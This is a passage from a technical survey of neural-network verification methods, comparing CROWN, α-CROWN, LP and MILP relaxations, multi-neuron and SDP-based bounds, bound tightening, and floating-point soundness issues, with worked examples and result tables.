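CROWN's lower bound, a ≥ αz, is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower edges, with weight 1 − α on a ≥ 0 and weight α on a ≥ z. An LP solver uses both edges and in effect finds the best weights. α-CROWN searches for the same weights by gradient steps.

Wang and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same value if both use the same fixed bounds on the hidden neurons and α-CROWN's slopes are optimal for the bound being computed. Gradient steps don't always find the optimal slopes, so in practice α-CROWN may be slightly looser. But Xu and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it could be 10 to 100 times faster than solving the linear program, because it can run entirely on a GPU.

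α-CROWN can also give tighter bounds than a linear program whose hidden-neuron bounds are fixed in advance. The edges of the triangles depend on l and u, so a solver that treated l and u as variables would no longer have a linear problem. α-CROWN has no such restriction. It computes l and u by backward passes with slopes of their own, and the gradient of the final bound extends to those slopes too.

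For example, suppose a skip connection gives a later neuron the input 5a₄ − s. If the slope used to bound z₄ from below is α, then z₄ lies in [−2.5 − 2α, 0.5], and the best upper bound on 5a₄ − s over the triangles is 5α/(3 + 2α). With the published slope of 1, the bound is 1, and a linear program that keeps that interval fixed cannot tighten it. Gradient-based tuning lowers α to 0, which reduces the bound to 0. This bound is exact, and it makes the later neuron stable.

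Xu and colleagues observed this on a real network. They set the slopes by a quick rule and built a linear program from the resulting bounds, which gave a much tighter output bound than CROWN's. They then tuned the slopes for 200 steps, and α-CROWN's bound soon became tighter than the linear program's. A new linear program, built from the tuned bounds, gave a slightly tighter bound still. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the developers of α,β-CROWN gave α-CROWN's advantage as their reason for not using an LP solver to tighten bounds.

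The advantage disappears if the linear program also gets the best possible bounds, found by solving such a program for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and using the results in the next layer. α-CROWN can match the final bounds from this procedure but not beat them. Joint tuning is a fast way to approach them.

### The single-neuron limit

Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that this limit applies to any method that replaces each ReLU with a convex region in the plane of z and a, using only that neuron's own l and u. Any such region contains the triangle, so the method's bound cannot be tighter than the linear program's. These methods include CROWN, α-CROWN with fixed l and u, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and DeepZ.

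Working with the dual problem doesn't avoid the limit. The dual of the linear program gives the same value as the program itself. Salman and colleagues prove that the dual of the original problem, which keeps the exact ReLUs and so seems stronger, also gives that value.

They also measured how much the limit matters, using more than 22 CPU-years to solve linear programs for every hidden neuron and output. The table shows the results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure after the attack column is the percentage of test images for which a method failed to prove that the classification was correct and robust. The fast method is Wong and Kolter's dual algorithm, which is closely related to CROWN.

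| Training | Largest pixel change | Misclassified or successfully attacked | MILP, one-hour limit | LP over triangles | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Minimises a bound from linear programming | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the first two networks, even the best single-neuron relaxation left far more images unproved than the MILP solver did. On the third, which was trained with a relaxation of this kind, no method could do much better.

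In the example, the linear program cannot give an upper bound below 3. At the input (1, 0), z₁ = z₂ = 1 and the true outputs are both 1. But the triangle allows a₁ = 1.5, because the point (1, 1.5) lies on its upper edge, a quarter of the way from (2, 2) to (−2, 0). The same holds for a₂, so the relaxed sum is 3. The intervals [−2, 2] for z₁ and z₂ are already exact, so better bounds on them cannot help. Each relaxed output satisfies its own triangle's constraints, so only a constraint on both outputs together can exclude the pair.

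### Constraints on several neurons

Such a constraint follows from the shape of the first layer's range. The pre-activations fill a diamond, where |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. Since max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2,

a₁ + a₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2 ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

This is the exact maximum. With it, z₃ is at most −1 and z₄ at most −0.5, so both second-layer neurons are stable and the MILP needs no binary variables for them.

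The k-ReLU method, a framework that *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) explains, finds constraints like this automatically. It

- picks a group of k neurons in one layer and encloses their joint pre-activations in a polytope, a region bounded by flat sides
- cuts the polytope into up to 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of neurons being on or off, so that every ReLU is linear on each piece
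- finds the smallest convex region, in the space of the k inputs and k outputs, that contains all the pieces
- adds the inequalities that describe this region to the linear program.

In the example, bounds on z₁, z₂, z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ together give exactly the diamond. The axes cut the diamond into four triangles, and the constraint above is one side of the region enclosing them.

Computation grows quickly with group size, because the number of pieces can double with each extra neuron and the region around them gets harder to find as the dimension rises. A layer of 1,024 neurons also has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples to choose from. A practical verifier therefore uses only some of the small groups.

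### One neuron and all its inputs

Another way past the limit is to relax neurons one at a time but keep their inputs separate. The triangle depends only on the weighted sum z, so inputs with the same sum get the same bounds on the output. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the smallest convex region containing all possible combinations of a neuron's inputs and output when each input has its own interval.

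Take a neuron a = max(0, w·x + b) with inputs xᵢ between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. Suppose for simplicity that all its weights are positive; for a negative weight, Lᵢ and Uᵢ trade places. For any set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their lower limits and the others at their upper limits. Choose I and one more input h so that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but adding h to I makes it negative. Then

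a ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(xₕ − Lₕ)/(Uₕ − Lₕ),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. If the neuron is unstable, these inequalities, together with a ≥ 0, a ≥ w·x + b and the input intervals, describe the region completely.

For neuron 1 in the example, the upper bounds are a₁ ≤ x₁ + 1 and a₁ ≤ x₂ + 1. The triangle's upper edge, a₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, is only their average. For neuron 2, the upper bounds are a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding a₁ ≤ x₂ + 1 and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, which is again the exact maximum. This requires no constraint containing both neurons' outputs, because these bounds keep the link through the shared input x₂ that the triangles lose.

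The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, one neuron can need about 5 × 10³⁰ of them. A program doesn't have to list them all, because given a point that the current relaxation allows, it can find the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs. A slightly slower version sorts the inputs by their distance from their lower limits, relative to the width of their intervals, smallest first. It adds them to I in that order until the next input would make ℓ(I) negative, and that input becomes h.

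Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this procedure. OptC2V solves a linear program over triangles, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron and solves again, for three rounds. FastC2V needs no LP solver. It runs a backward pass, finds an input that attains the bound, and computes each neuron's relaxed output there. It then replaces any upper line that violates one of the new inequalities and repeats the backward pass. In the example, x₁ + 2 reaches its maximum of 3 at x₁ = 1 for any x₂. If FastC2V picks the input (1, 0), it replaces both upper lines and gets the exact bound of 2 at once. If it picks (1, 1), it replaces only neuron 2's line and needs a second round.

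### What the tighter relaxations gained

The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified, counting misclassified images as failures. kPoly is a verifier based on k-ReLU, and PRIMA is a later multi-neuron verifier. PRIMA's results come from Wang and colleagues' 2021 comparison on the same networks and images, and the rest come from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues in 2020. The last column gives the number of correctly classified images on which attacks failed, so no verifier could exceed that number.

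| Network | DeepPoly | LP over triangles | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | PRIMA | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 160 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 441 | 510 | 842 |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200 | 259 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 506 | 624 | 911 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 162 | 242 | 274 | 436 | 347 | 598 | 746 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 652 | 743 | 691 | 771 | 736 | 775 | 831 |
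| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 | 373 | 390 | 398 | 399 | 446 | 482 |

FastC2V beat the full linear program on four of these five networks, so one well-chosen upper line often gave better results than all three edges of the triangle. It was also faster than the linear program. On the network with eight layers of 200 neurons, FastC2V took 57 seconds per image, compared with 2,825 for the linear program, 3,451 for OptC2V and 5.6 for DeepPoly. kPoly and PRIMA took 464 and 395 seconds on the same network, but on different hardware.

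*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) moved the whole-input relaxation to GPUs. Its solver works on the dual problem, where each inequality becomes a variable. It starts with the dual of the big-M relaxation, takes gradient steps, and adds variables for the most violated inequalities as it goes. As in α-CROWN, every intermediate result is a valid bound. The method found better bounds than a general-purpose solver in about a tenth of the time.

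De Palma and colleagues also found that the whole-input inequalities must be combined with the neuron's own bounds, l and u. Without these bounds, the relaxation can be looser than the triangle. For neuron 4 in the example, the intervals [0, 2] for a₁ and a₂ allow z₄ to reach 1.5, although its CROWN upper bound is 0.5. Using both sets of constraints and a binary variable for each unstable neuron still gives an exact MILP, with a tighter relaxation than the big-M encoding alone.

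Since then, verifiers have mostly gained more by splitting the problem into many cases and bounding each one with little computation. Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN, the basis of the competition-winning α,β-CROWN, takes this approach. In their 2021 comparison, β-CROWN verified at least as many images as PRIMA on all nine networks.

There is also a theoretical reason to combine relaxation with splitting. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that even multi-neuron relaxations cannot give exact bounds for every ReLU network. A small case shows how precision can be lost between layers. Let a single input x range from −1 to 1, and let the first layer compute p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x). At least one of them is always zero. But x = 1 gives (1, 0) and x = −1 gives (0, 1), so any convex region that contains both also contains their average,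 (0.5, 0.5). Now let the rest of the network compute

p + q − max(0, p − q) − max(0, q − p),

which is twice the smaller of p and q. Its true value is always 0, but at the average point it is 1. No convex constraint on the first layer, however many neurons it involves, can remove that point.

Splitting the input interval at x = 0 solves the problem, because every ReLU is then stable in each half. The 2024 paper proves that multi-neuron relaxations become exact in general after either dividing the input region into suitable convex pieces or adding a polynomial number of specially designed neurons to the network. Single-neuron relaxations cannot become exact in general by adding such neurons, and they need more convex pieces than multi-neuron relaxations do.

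### Euclidean perturbations

So far the allowed inputs have formed a box. Another common choice is a ball, which contains every input within Euclidean distance ρ of the original image. CROWN can maximise its final linear function over a ball exactly, using the dual norm. However, it chooses the lines for each ReLU from that neuron's own pre-activation interval, so the lines must be valid for every combination of pre-activations in the box formed by these intervals.

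The smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far in 784 dimensions. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that using the box in place of the ball can loosen bounds by a factor of up to √n.

The effect already appears in two dimensions. Replace the input square of the example with the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. The pair (z₁, z₂) then fills a disc of radius √2, and each neuron has the interval [−√2, √2]. CROWN's upper lines are a ≤ z/2 + √2/2, so

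s ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + √2 = x₁ + √2 ≤ 2.41.

The true maximum is 2. The constant has to be as large as √2 only to cover corners of the box, such as (√2, −√2), which lie outside the disc.

Semidefinite programming (SDP) can use the shape of the ball. It optimises over matrices without negative eigenvalues, whose entries can represent products of different neurons' values. An SDP relaxation of a layer with n neurons has about n² variables and takes time that grows roughly as n³, so it becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons.

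SDP-CROWN uses this theory to derive a formula that fits into CROWN's backward pass. Suppose the pre-activations z of a layer lie in a ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ. For any coefficients c, any slopes g and any number λ > 0,

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ], with φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

This is valid because the term (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ²) is never positive inside the ball. Adding it to c·ReLU(z) − g·z therefore cannot increase the function there, so the new function's minimum over all z is a lower bound on the original function inside the ball. That minimum splits into a separate quadratic problem for each neuron, with the solution above.

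To bound s from above on the disc, we apply the formula to −s, with c = (−1, −1) and CROWN's slopes, g = (−½, −½). The constant in the upper bound becomes ½(2λ + 1/(2λ)), which has its minimum of 1 at λ = ½. So s ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, and the bound of 2 is exact. For n neurons with a ball centred at zero, the same calculation lowers the constant by the full factor of √n, from nρ/2 to √n·ρ/2.

SDP-CROWN adds only one parameter, λ, to each layer and tunes it along with the slopes. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 65,000 neurons, it verified 63.5% of the test images, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN. However, training had kept this network's Lipschitz constant small, which limits how fast the outputs can change with the input. Even multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, a very crude method, verified 47.5%.

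### Keeping the shape of the mapped ball

SDP-CROWN is less effective on ordinary networks because of how it propagates the ball through the layers. A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses this in a new ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons, and the new ellipsoid can be much wider.

For example, let z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂ on the unit disc. The two neurons never differ by more than 0.2, so their range is a thin ellipse along the diagonal. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipse in a disc of radius 1.41, which is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. The disc allows z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1 together, and it barely trims the corners of the interval box, which are 1.42 from the center.

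*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that keeps the tilted shape. In addition to the interval and ellipsoid constraints, it requires z to equal Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. It also tunes the slopes g freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN's family of lines. Free tuning matters when the ellipsoid is not centred at zero, because α-CROWN's slopes may not be the best for the smaller region.

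The exact version of the new constraint would be slow. It involves a number σ that must be at least the largest eigenvalue of a matrix M, built from the weights, the size of the ellipsoid and the tuning parameters. Chiu and colleagues replace this with a simpler condition, that for every row i

σ ≥ Mᵢᵢ + Σ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the other entries of the row and the scaling factors l can be any positive numbers. By a classical theorem of Gershgorin, such a σ is at least as large as every eigenvalue. An unnecessarily large σ loosens the bound but never invalidates it, so the method can tune l by gradient steps too. In a convolutional layer, most entries of M are zero, because two inputs interact only if they fall within the same window. A GPU can therefore compute the row sums without storing the full matrix.

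The table gives the percentage of images verified on five networks trained without any limit on the Lipschitz constant. BICCOS is a verifier that combines branching with extra linear constraints. β-CROWN, which also branches, came within one percentage point of BICCOS on every network.

| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching | Upper limit from attacks |
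|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 0.15 | 3% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0.25 | 0% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 5% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

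The new method verified between 17 and 57.5 percentage points more images than the best earlier method on each network, and between 27 and 63.5 points more with branching. Without branching, it took 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with 7 to 8 for SDP-CROWN and about 2.5 for α-CROWN. The branching verifiers had a limit of 150 seconds. On nine networks with small Lipschitz constants, where SDP-CROWN's ellipsoids were already nearly tight, the gain over SDP-CROWN was only 2 to 11.5 points.

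These five networks are small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the experiments applied the new constraint only to the first layer. There the mapped shape is exact, because the input set is a ball. In later layers, the method would start from an approximation of the previous layer's outputs and carry over its error. It also supports only ReLUs. Chiu and colleagues derive a version for other input sets, including boxes, but tested only Euclidean balls, so the large gains are weak evidence for how it would perform on the box-shaped problems that MILP verifiers usually solve. The paper reports verified accuracy, which measures only the final output bound, but not how many hidden neurons the method makes stable.

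## Bounds from solving linear and mixed-integer programs

In the four-neuron network, CROWN, α-CROWN and the linear program over triangles all give 3 as the upper bound on s = a₁ + a₂. A MILP solver can find the true maximum, 2, because it keeps the binary variables that those methods relax. Optimisation-based bound tightening (OBBT) uses a solver to minimise and maximise the pre-activation of every hidden neuron. The resulting bounds are valid but usually loose with linear programs and exact with MILPs, though the time to solve the MILPs can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons in the earlier layers.

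### Two optimisation problems per neuron

OBBT bounds a neuron in layer k by maximising and then minimising its pre-activation, subject to the input box and the encoding of layers 1 to k − 1. That encoding also requires bounds, so the procedure starts from bounds that are quick to compute, such as interval bounds, and works forwards through the layers. *DCEmbed* uses OBBT as a baseline, and uses each layer's tightened bounds in the optimisation problems for the next layer.

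The MILP version encodes the earlier layers exactly, so its optimum is the neuron's true minimum or maximum. Tighter bounds on earlier neurons make this optimum faster to find but don't change it. In the LP version, they also tighten the resulting bound, because they shrink the triangles.

In the example, interval bounds are exact on the first layer, so only the second layer requires solving programs. There, the linear program gives s a maximum of 3. The MILP solver starts from the same relaxation and then branches. Setting δ₁ = 0 lowers the relaxed maximum to 2. Setting δ₁ = 1 leaves the maximum at 3, because at the input (1, 1) the relaxation still lets a₂ be 1 instead of 0. Splitting the δ₁ = 1 case on δ₂ gives 2 in both halves, so after five linear programs the solver has proved that the maximum is 2.

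| Version | Range of s | Range of z₃ | Range of z₄ | Unstable neurons in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | [0, 3] | [−3, 0] | [−2.5, 0.5] | 1 |
| MILP | [0, 2] | [−3, −1] | [−2.5, −0.5] | 0 |

The LP and MILP versions both prove that neuron 3 is always off. Only the MILP version proves this for neuron 4, because the LP version is subject to the single-neuron limit.

As *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes, the LP version solves two linear programs per neuron. A network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons needs 8,192 programs, or 6,144 if interval arithmetic bounds the first layer. The programs also grow with depth, because those for each layer include all the layers before it. In the MILP version, each of these problems is NP-hard. Plate and colleagues report that tightening bounds with MILPs quickly took more time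 than it saved later, so they used only linear programs. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the relaxed problem as the typical choice.

Plate and colleagues' formulation can also include known limits on the network's output. Verification supplies such a limit because a counterexample must violate the claim, which here means y ≥ 1. With triangles built from the loose interval bounds for the second layer, y ≤ 0.625s, so a counterexample needs s ≥ 1.6. This raises the lower bounds to −1.4 for z₃ and −0.9 for z₄. With the resulting smaller triangles, a counterexample needs s ≥ 2.56, which would make neuron 4 always on. After this second round, y can be at most 0.81, so no counterexample exists and the claim is proved without branching. The intermediate bounds hold only for counterexamples (neuron 4 is actually always off), so they can't be used for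 other questions about the same network.

### Stopping as soon as a neuron is stable

Once a neuron is known to be stable, tightening its bounds further doesn't strengthen the encoding. Tjeng and colleagues use this fact in a procedure they call progressive bounds tightening. For each neuron, the program runs its bounding methods from fastest to slowest. Each method first computes an upper bound, and the program stops working on that neuron if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise the method computes a lower bound, and the program stops if this is zero or more. If the neuron is still unstable, the program tries the next method.

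In the example, intervals leave both second-layer neurons unstable. For neuron 3, the linear program for the upper bound returns 0, so the verifier skips the one for the lower bound. Neuron 4 needs both linear programs and remains unstable. If a MILP is the third method, its upper bound of −0.5 shows that neuron 4 is stable. This takes three linear programs and one MILP, whereas always computing both bounds with both methods would take four of each.

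Tjeng and colleagues used only intervals and linear programs. In their measurements from the late 2010s, computing the bounds for the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs took 3.44 seconds per image, compared with 7.66 seconds when they skipped the intervals and used linear programs from the start. The average number of search nodes was the same either way, so starting with intervals did not weaken the encoding. At the output layer, they similarly stopped tightening the bounds on the score of any label that could no longer be the highest. They also suggested adding a method of intermediate speed, such as Fast-Lin, between intervals and linear programs. CROWN can also fill this role, as it already does in Luna.

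A program can also stop a single MILP early. While maximising a pre-activation, the solver maintains an upper bound on the maximum, which falls as the search proceeds. Zhao and colleagues stop the solve when this bound reaches zero, because the neuron is then always off. When minimising, they stop once the lower bound rises above zero. For z₃ in the example, the upper bound is 0 before any branching, so the solver could stop there without finding the true maximum of −1.

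### Time limits and parallel solves

Some neurons never become stable, and for these the solver can spend hours on small improvements. Zhao and colleagues allow 30 seconds per problem because they found that many bounds hardly improve after that. They tested the limit on one benchmark problem in 2024. Without it, tightening the third and fourth ReLU layers took more than four hours, so they gave each problem 24 threads instead of 2. The limit made little difference to the number of stable neurons.

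The problems for one layer are independent, so different processors can solve them at the same time, but the layers must be processed in order. Zhao and colleagues used two threads per neuron, or 512 threads for each 256-neuron layer. With the 30-second limit on both the maximum and the minimum, a layer takes at most a minute. Solving the same problems one after another could take more than four hours per layer, so the method's running time depends heavily on the hardware.

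Extra processors often help more in computing these bounds than in the final search. Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues (2021) note in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* that branch and bound is hard to parallelise and may gain little from extra processors.

### Including only a few layers at a time

Tjeng and colleagues describe two ways to make an OBBT problem smaller while keeping its bounds valid. One is to relax some of the binary variables. The other is to cut the network at an earlier layer, discard everything before the cut, and let the neurons at the cut vary independently within their known bounds. Both changes only add possible values, so the maximum can rise but not fall. The LP version of OBBT relaxes every binary variable and cuts nothing. Interval arithmetic cuts at the layer just before the neuron being bounded.

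Zhao and colleagues' rolling-horizon method keeps the binary variables but includes only a fixed number of layers in each MILP. With a horizon of two, the MILPs for layer 3 start from the outputs of layer 1, and those for layer 4 start from the outputs of layer 2. The MILPs therefore stop growing with depth.

In the example, a horizon of one would treat a₁ and a₂ as independent and give the interval bound s ≤ 4. A horizon of two reaches the input and gives the exact maximum of 2. For the third-layer neuron from earlier, with pre-activation z₅ = y − 1, the window starts at a₁ and a₂, so it omits the constraint that they cannot both be 2. But the bounds from earlier windows, z₃ ≤ −1 and z₄ ≤ −0.5, keep some of this information. They imply that both of those neurons are off, so y is 0 and z₅ is exactly −1.

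How much they carry depends on the network. Zhao and colleagues used horizons of two, three and five for networks with three, five and seven layers. On the benchmark problem mentioned above, a horizon of two stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a horizon of three stabilised almost as many as full-depth MILPs with the same time limit. A cut does not always loosen the final bounds, because the solver can make more progress on a smaller program in 30 seconds. Across the whole benchmark, the method left slightly fewer unstable neurons than full-depth OBBT.

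### Tighter linear programs from grouped inputs

The LP version can also improve if the encoding itself has a tighter relaxation. Tsay and colleagues divide the inputs of each neuron into N groups. Let pₙ be the weighted sum of the inputs in group n, with bounds Lₙ and Uₙ, so that z = p₁ + … + p_N + b. For any set I of groups, the neuron's output satisfies

a ≤ Σ (pₙ − (1 − δ)Lₙ) + δ(b + Σ Uₙ),

where the first sum runs over the groups in I and the second over the remaining groups. If the neuron is on, δ = 1 and the right-hand side is z with some of the group sums replaced by their maxima. If it is off, δ = 0 and the right-hand side is a sum of terms pₙ − Lₙ, none of which is negative. The constraint is valid in both cases.

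These constraints are the usual big-M encoding when there is one group, and they give the whole-input relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues when each input has its own group. Intermediate numbers of groups give intermediate relaxations. Writing out a relaxation in full would take 2ᴺ constraints, but Tsay and colleagues obtain the same relaxation by adding N variables.

In the example, each first-layer neuron has two inputs, so two groups are enough for the tightest relaxation. Solving a linear program over this encoding therefore gives the exact maximum of s and proves, without branching, that neuron 4 is always off.

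Linear programs can also bound the group sums. The encoding can then capture relationships within a group, which a relaxation over a box does not account for. This requires 2N + 2 linear programs per neuron, including the two for z itself, so four groups require ten instead of two.

The table shows how many verification problems Tsay and colleagues solved in 2021 with a limit of one hour per problem. They used OBBT in every case. CNN1 and CNN2 are convolutional networks.

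| Network | Largest pixel change | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN1 | 0.05 | 82 | 92 | 90 |
| Digits, CNN1 | 0.075 | 30 | 52 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN1 | 0.01 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN2 | 0.01 | 40 | 72 | 35 |

Two groups did at least as well as four in every row. On the last network, four groups did worse than the plain encoding, because the tighter relaxation no longer made up for the extra work of solving a larger program at every node. Tsay and colleagues sort the inputs by weight and group similar weights together, so that a few large weights don't hide the effect of the others. On a related task with OBBT, badly chosen groups did worse than no groups. The plain encoding was still used as a baseline in 2026.

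### Linear and exact bounds on 96 networks

In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) compared the LP and MILP versions on 96 digit classifiers. They trained the classifiers with four architectures, two kinds of weight penalty at three strengths, and four thresholds below which they set weights to zero. For every neuron, they computed bounds with both methods, allowing up to an hour per bound.

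The LP bounds were close to the MILP bounds on most networks and took much less time to compute. The gap between them grew exponentially from layer to layer. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, an LP bound was twice as large as the MILP bound. Stronger penalties and more zero weights sped up the MILPs more than the LPs.

Badilla and colleagues then put each set of bounds into a verification MILP. They included a third set, "naive" bounds, which use a single number for a whole layer:

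largest |z| ≤ (largest row sum of |W|) × (largest output bound of the previous layer) + (largest |bias|).

This is even looser than interval arithmetic. In the example, it gives 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, so z₃ and z₄ both get the range [−7, 7].

Badilla and colleagues used one network of each architecture and ten images per network, with pixel changes of up to 0.18 and a time limit of one hour. The MILP bounds led to the most problems solved to optimality, followed by the LP bounds and then the naive ones. For problems solved to within 1% of the optimum, the LP bounds did best overall. All three sets of bounds were enough to get within 1% on shallow networks. The LP bounds beat the MILP bounds on a network with two layers of 800 neurons, while the MILP bounds were best on the deepest networks. Badilla and colleagues recommend LP bounds as a general rule, and suggest a hybrid with naive bounds in the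 first layers, LP bounds in the middle and MILP bounds in the deepest layers.

Ten images per architecture is a small sample, and tighter bounds cannot make the relaxation worse, so the cases where LP bounds beat MILP bounds are probably due to chance differences in the search. The one-hour limit excludes the time spent computing the bounds, which favours the MILP version unless many verification problems share the same bounds. Badilla and colleagues seem to have computed the bounds once per network, over all possible images, so problems can share them. But Tjeng and colleagues' ablation showed that such bounds are much looser than bounds for the small box around one image. Badilla and colleagues' study tested neither interval arithmetic nor CROWN, so it cannot show whether linear programs are worth their extra time compared with either. In 2025, Plate and colleagues reached a similar conclusion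 about the choice between linear programs and MILPs, using different networks.

### What a solver's answer proves

If a MILP solver runs out of time while maximising a neuron's value, it reports the value of the best solution it has found and the dual bound, which it has proved no solution can exceed. Only the dual bound is a valid upper bound for the neuron.

Suppose a neuron has pre-activation s − 1.5, whose true maximum is 0.5, and the solver stops before branching. It may have tried only the input (0.5, 0), where s = 1 and the pre-activation is −0.5. Using −0.5 as the upper bound would wrongly treat the neuron as always off, although it is on at the input (1, 0). The dual bound is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is loose but safe. Tjeng and colleagues point out that such a bound is usable even if the solve doesn't finish, contrary to an earlier paper's claim. If the solver reports no dual bound,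 Badilla and colleagues use their naive bound instead. Tsay and colleagues use interval bounds when a linear program exceeds its five-second limit.

Even when a solver finishes, its answer is only approximately correct. Solvers use floating-point numbers and accept small violations of the constraints, typically around one part in a million. Large coefficients magnify these violations. If u = 100,000 and the solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as zero, a neuron that is supposedly off can output 1. This may produce a false counterexample, which one can detect by running the network on it. Errors in the other direction can produce a false proof, for instance by making a neuron seem always off, and running the network on a few inputs is unlikely to reveal this. Tight bounds reduce this danger by keeping the coefficients small.

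### Published cases of unsound verification

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such errors can invalidate a robustness proof. They attacked MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers that they had trained to be robust. Their method has three steps:

- It adjusts the brightness of an image until the verifier only just proves it robust, so that a brightness change of less than 10⁻⁷ would make the proof fail.
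- It uses the verifier to find an image in the box that the network almost misclassifies.
- It makes tiny random changes to that image, about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, until rounding errors in the network push it into the wrong class.

The result is a misclassified image inside a box that the verifier had certified as containing none. Jia and Rinard found such images for several implementations of the same network, on both CPUs and GPUs. They needed a different image for each implementation because each adds numbers in a different order and so rounds differently. A perfectly accurate solver would not prevent this, since it would prove a property of the network in exact arithmetic, while the computer runs it with rounding.

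The attack on a fixed network works only very close to the decision boundary. Someone who can also choose the weights can do more damage. Jia and Rinard built networks for which CROWN also gave wrong results. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding errors to design networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. Such errors can be large when numbers of very different sizes are added or subtracted. In standard double precision, for example, (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ evaluates to 0. Such attacks matter if a company verifies networks from suppliers it doesn't trust.

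Programming mistakes also cause unsound results. The planted counterexamples in *SoundnessBench* revealed bugs in the well-known verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the competition then adopted a version of the benchmark.

### Certificates in exact arithmetic

Instead of trusting the solver, one can ask it for evidence and check that separately. For a linear program, the evidence is a list of multipliers. Write the constraints as Av ≤ q, where v holds all the variables. To prove that c·v ≤ τ, it is enough to find multipliers η, none of them negative, with

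ηA = c and η·q ≤ τ.

Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives the claimed bound. Gokavarapu calls η an entailment certificate and proves that one exists for every bound that holds over the linear program. If the weights and bounds are fractions, as all floating-point numbers are, the multipliers can be fractions too, so a short program can check them without rounding.

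In the example, the bound s ≤ 3 follows from three constraints:

- a₁ − (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 1
- a₂ − (x₁ − x₂)/2 ≤ 1
- x₁ ≤ 1

The constraints, each with a multiplier of 1, add up to a₁ + a₂ ≤ 3, which proves that neuron 3 is always off. The first two constraints are triangle edges and depend on the bounds of z₁ and z₂, so a full proof also needs certificates for those bounds.

A solver rounds its multipliers, so they usually fail the equality slightly. If it returns 0.999999 for the last one, the constants add up to 2.999999, but the left-hand side still contains −0.000001x₁, so 2.999999 is not a bound on s. Adding another 0.000001 times the constraint x₁ ≤ 1 removes the leftover term and restores the bound of 3. This repair is always possible because every variable in the encoding has an upper and a lower limit, though it may loosen the bound a little.

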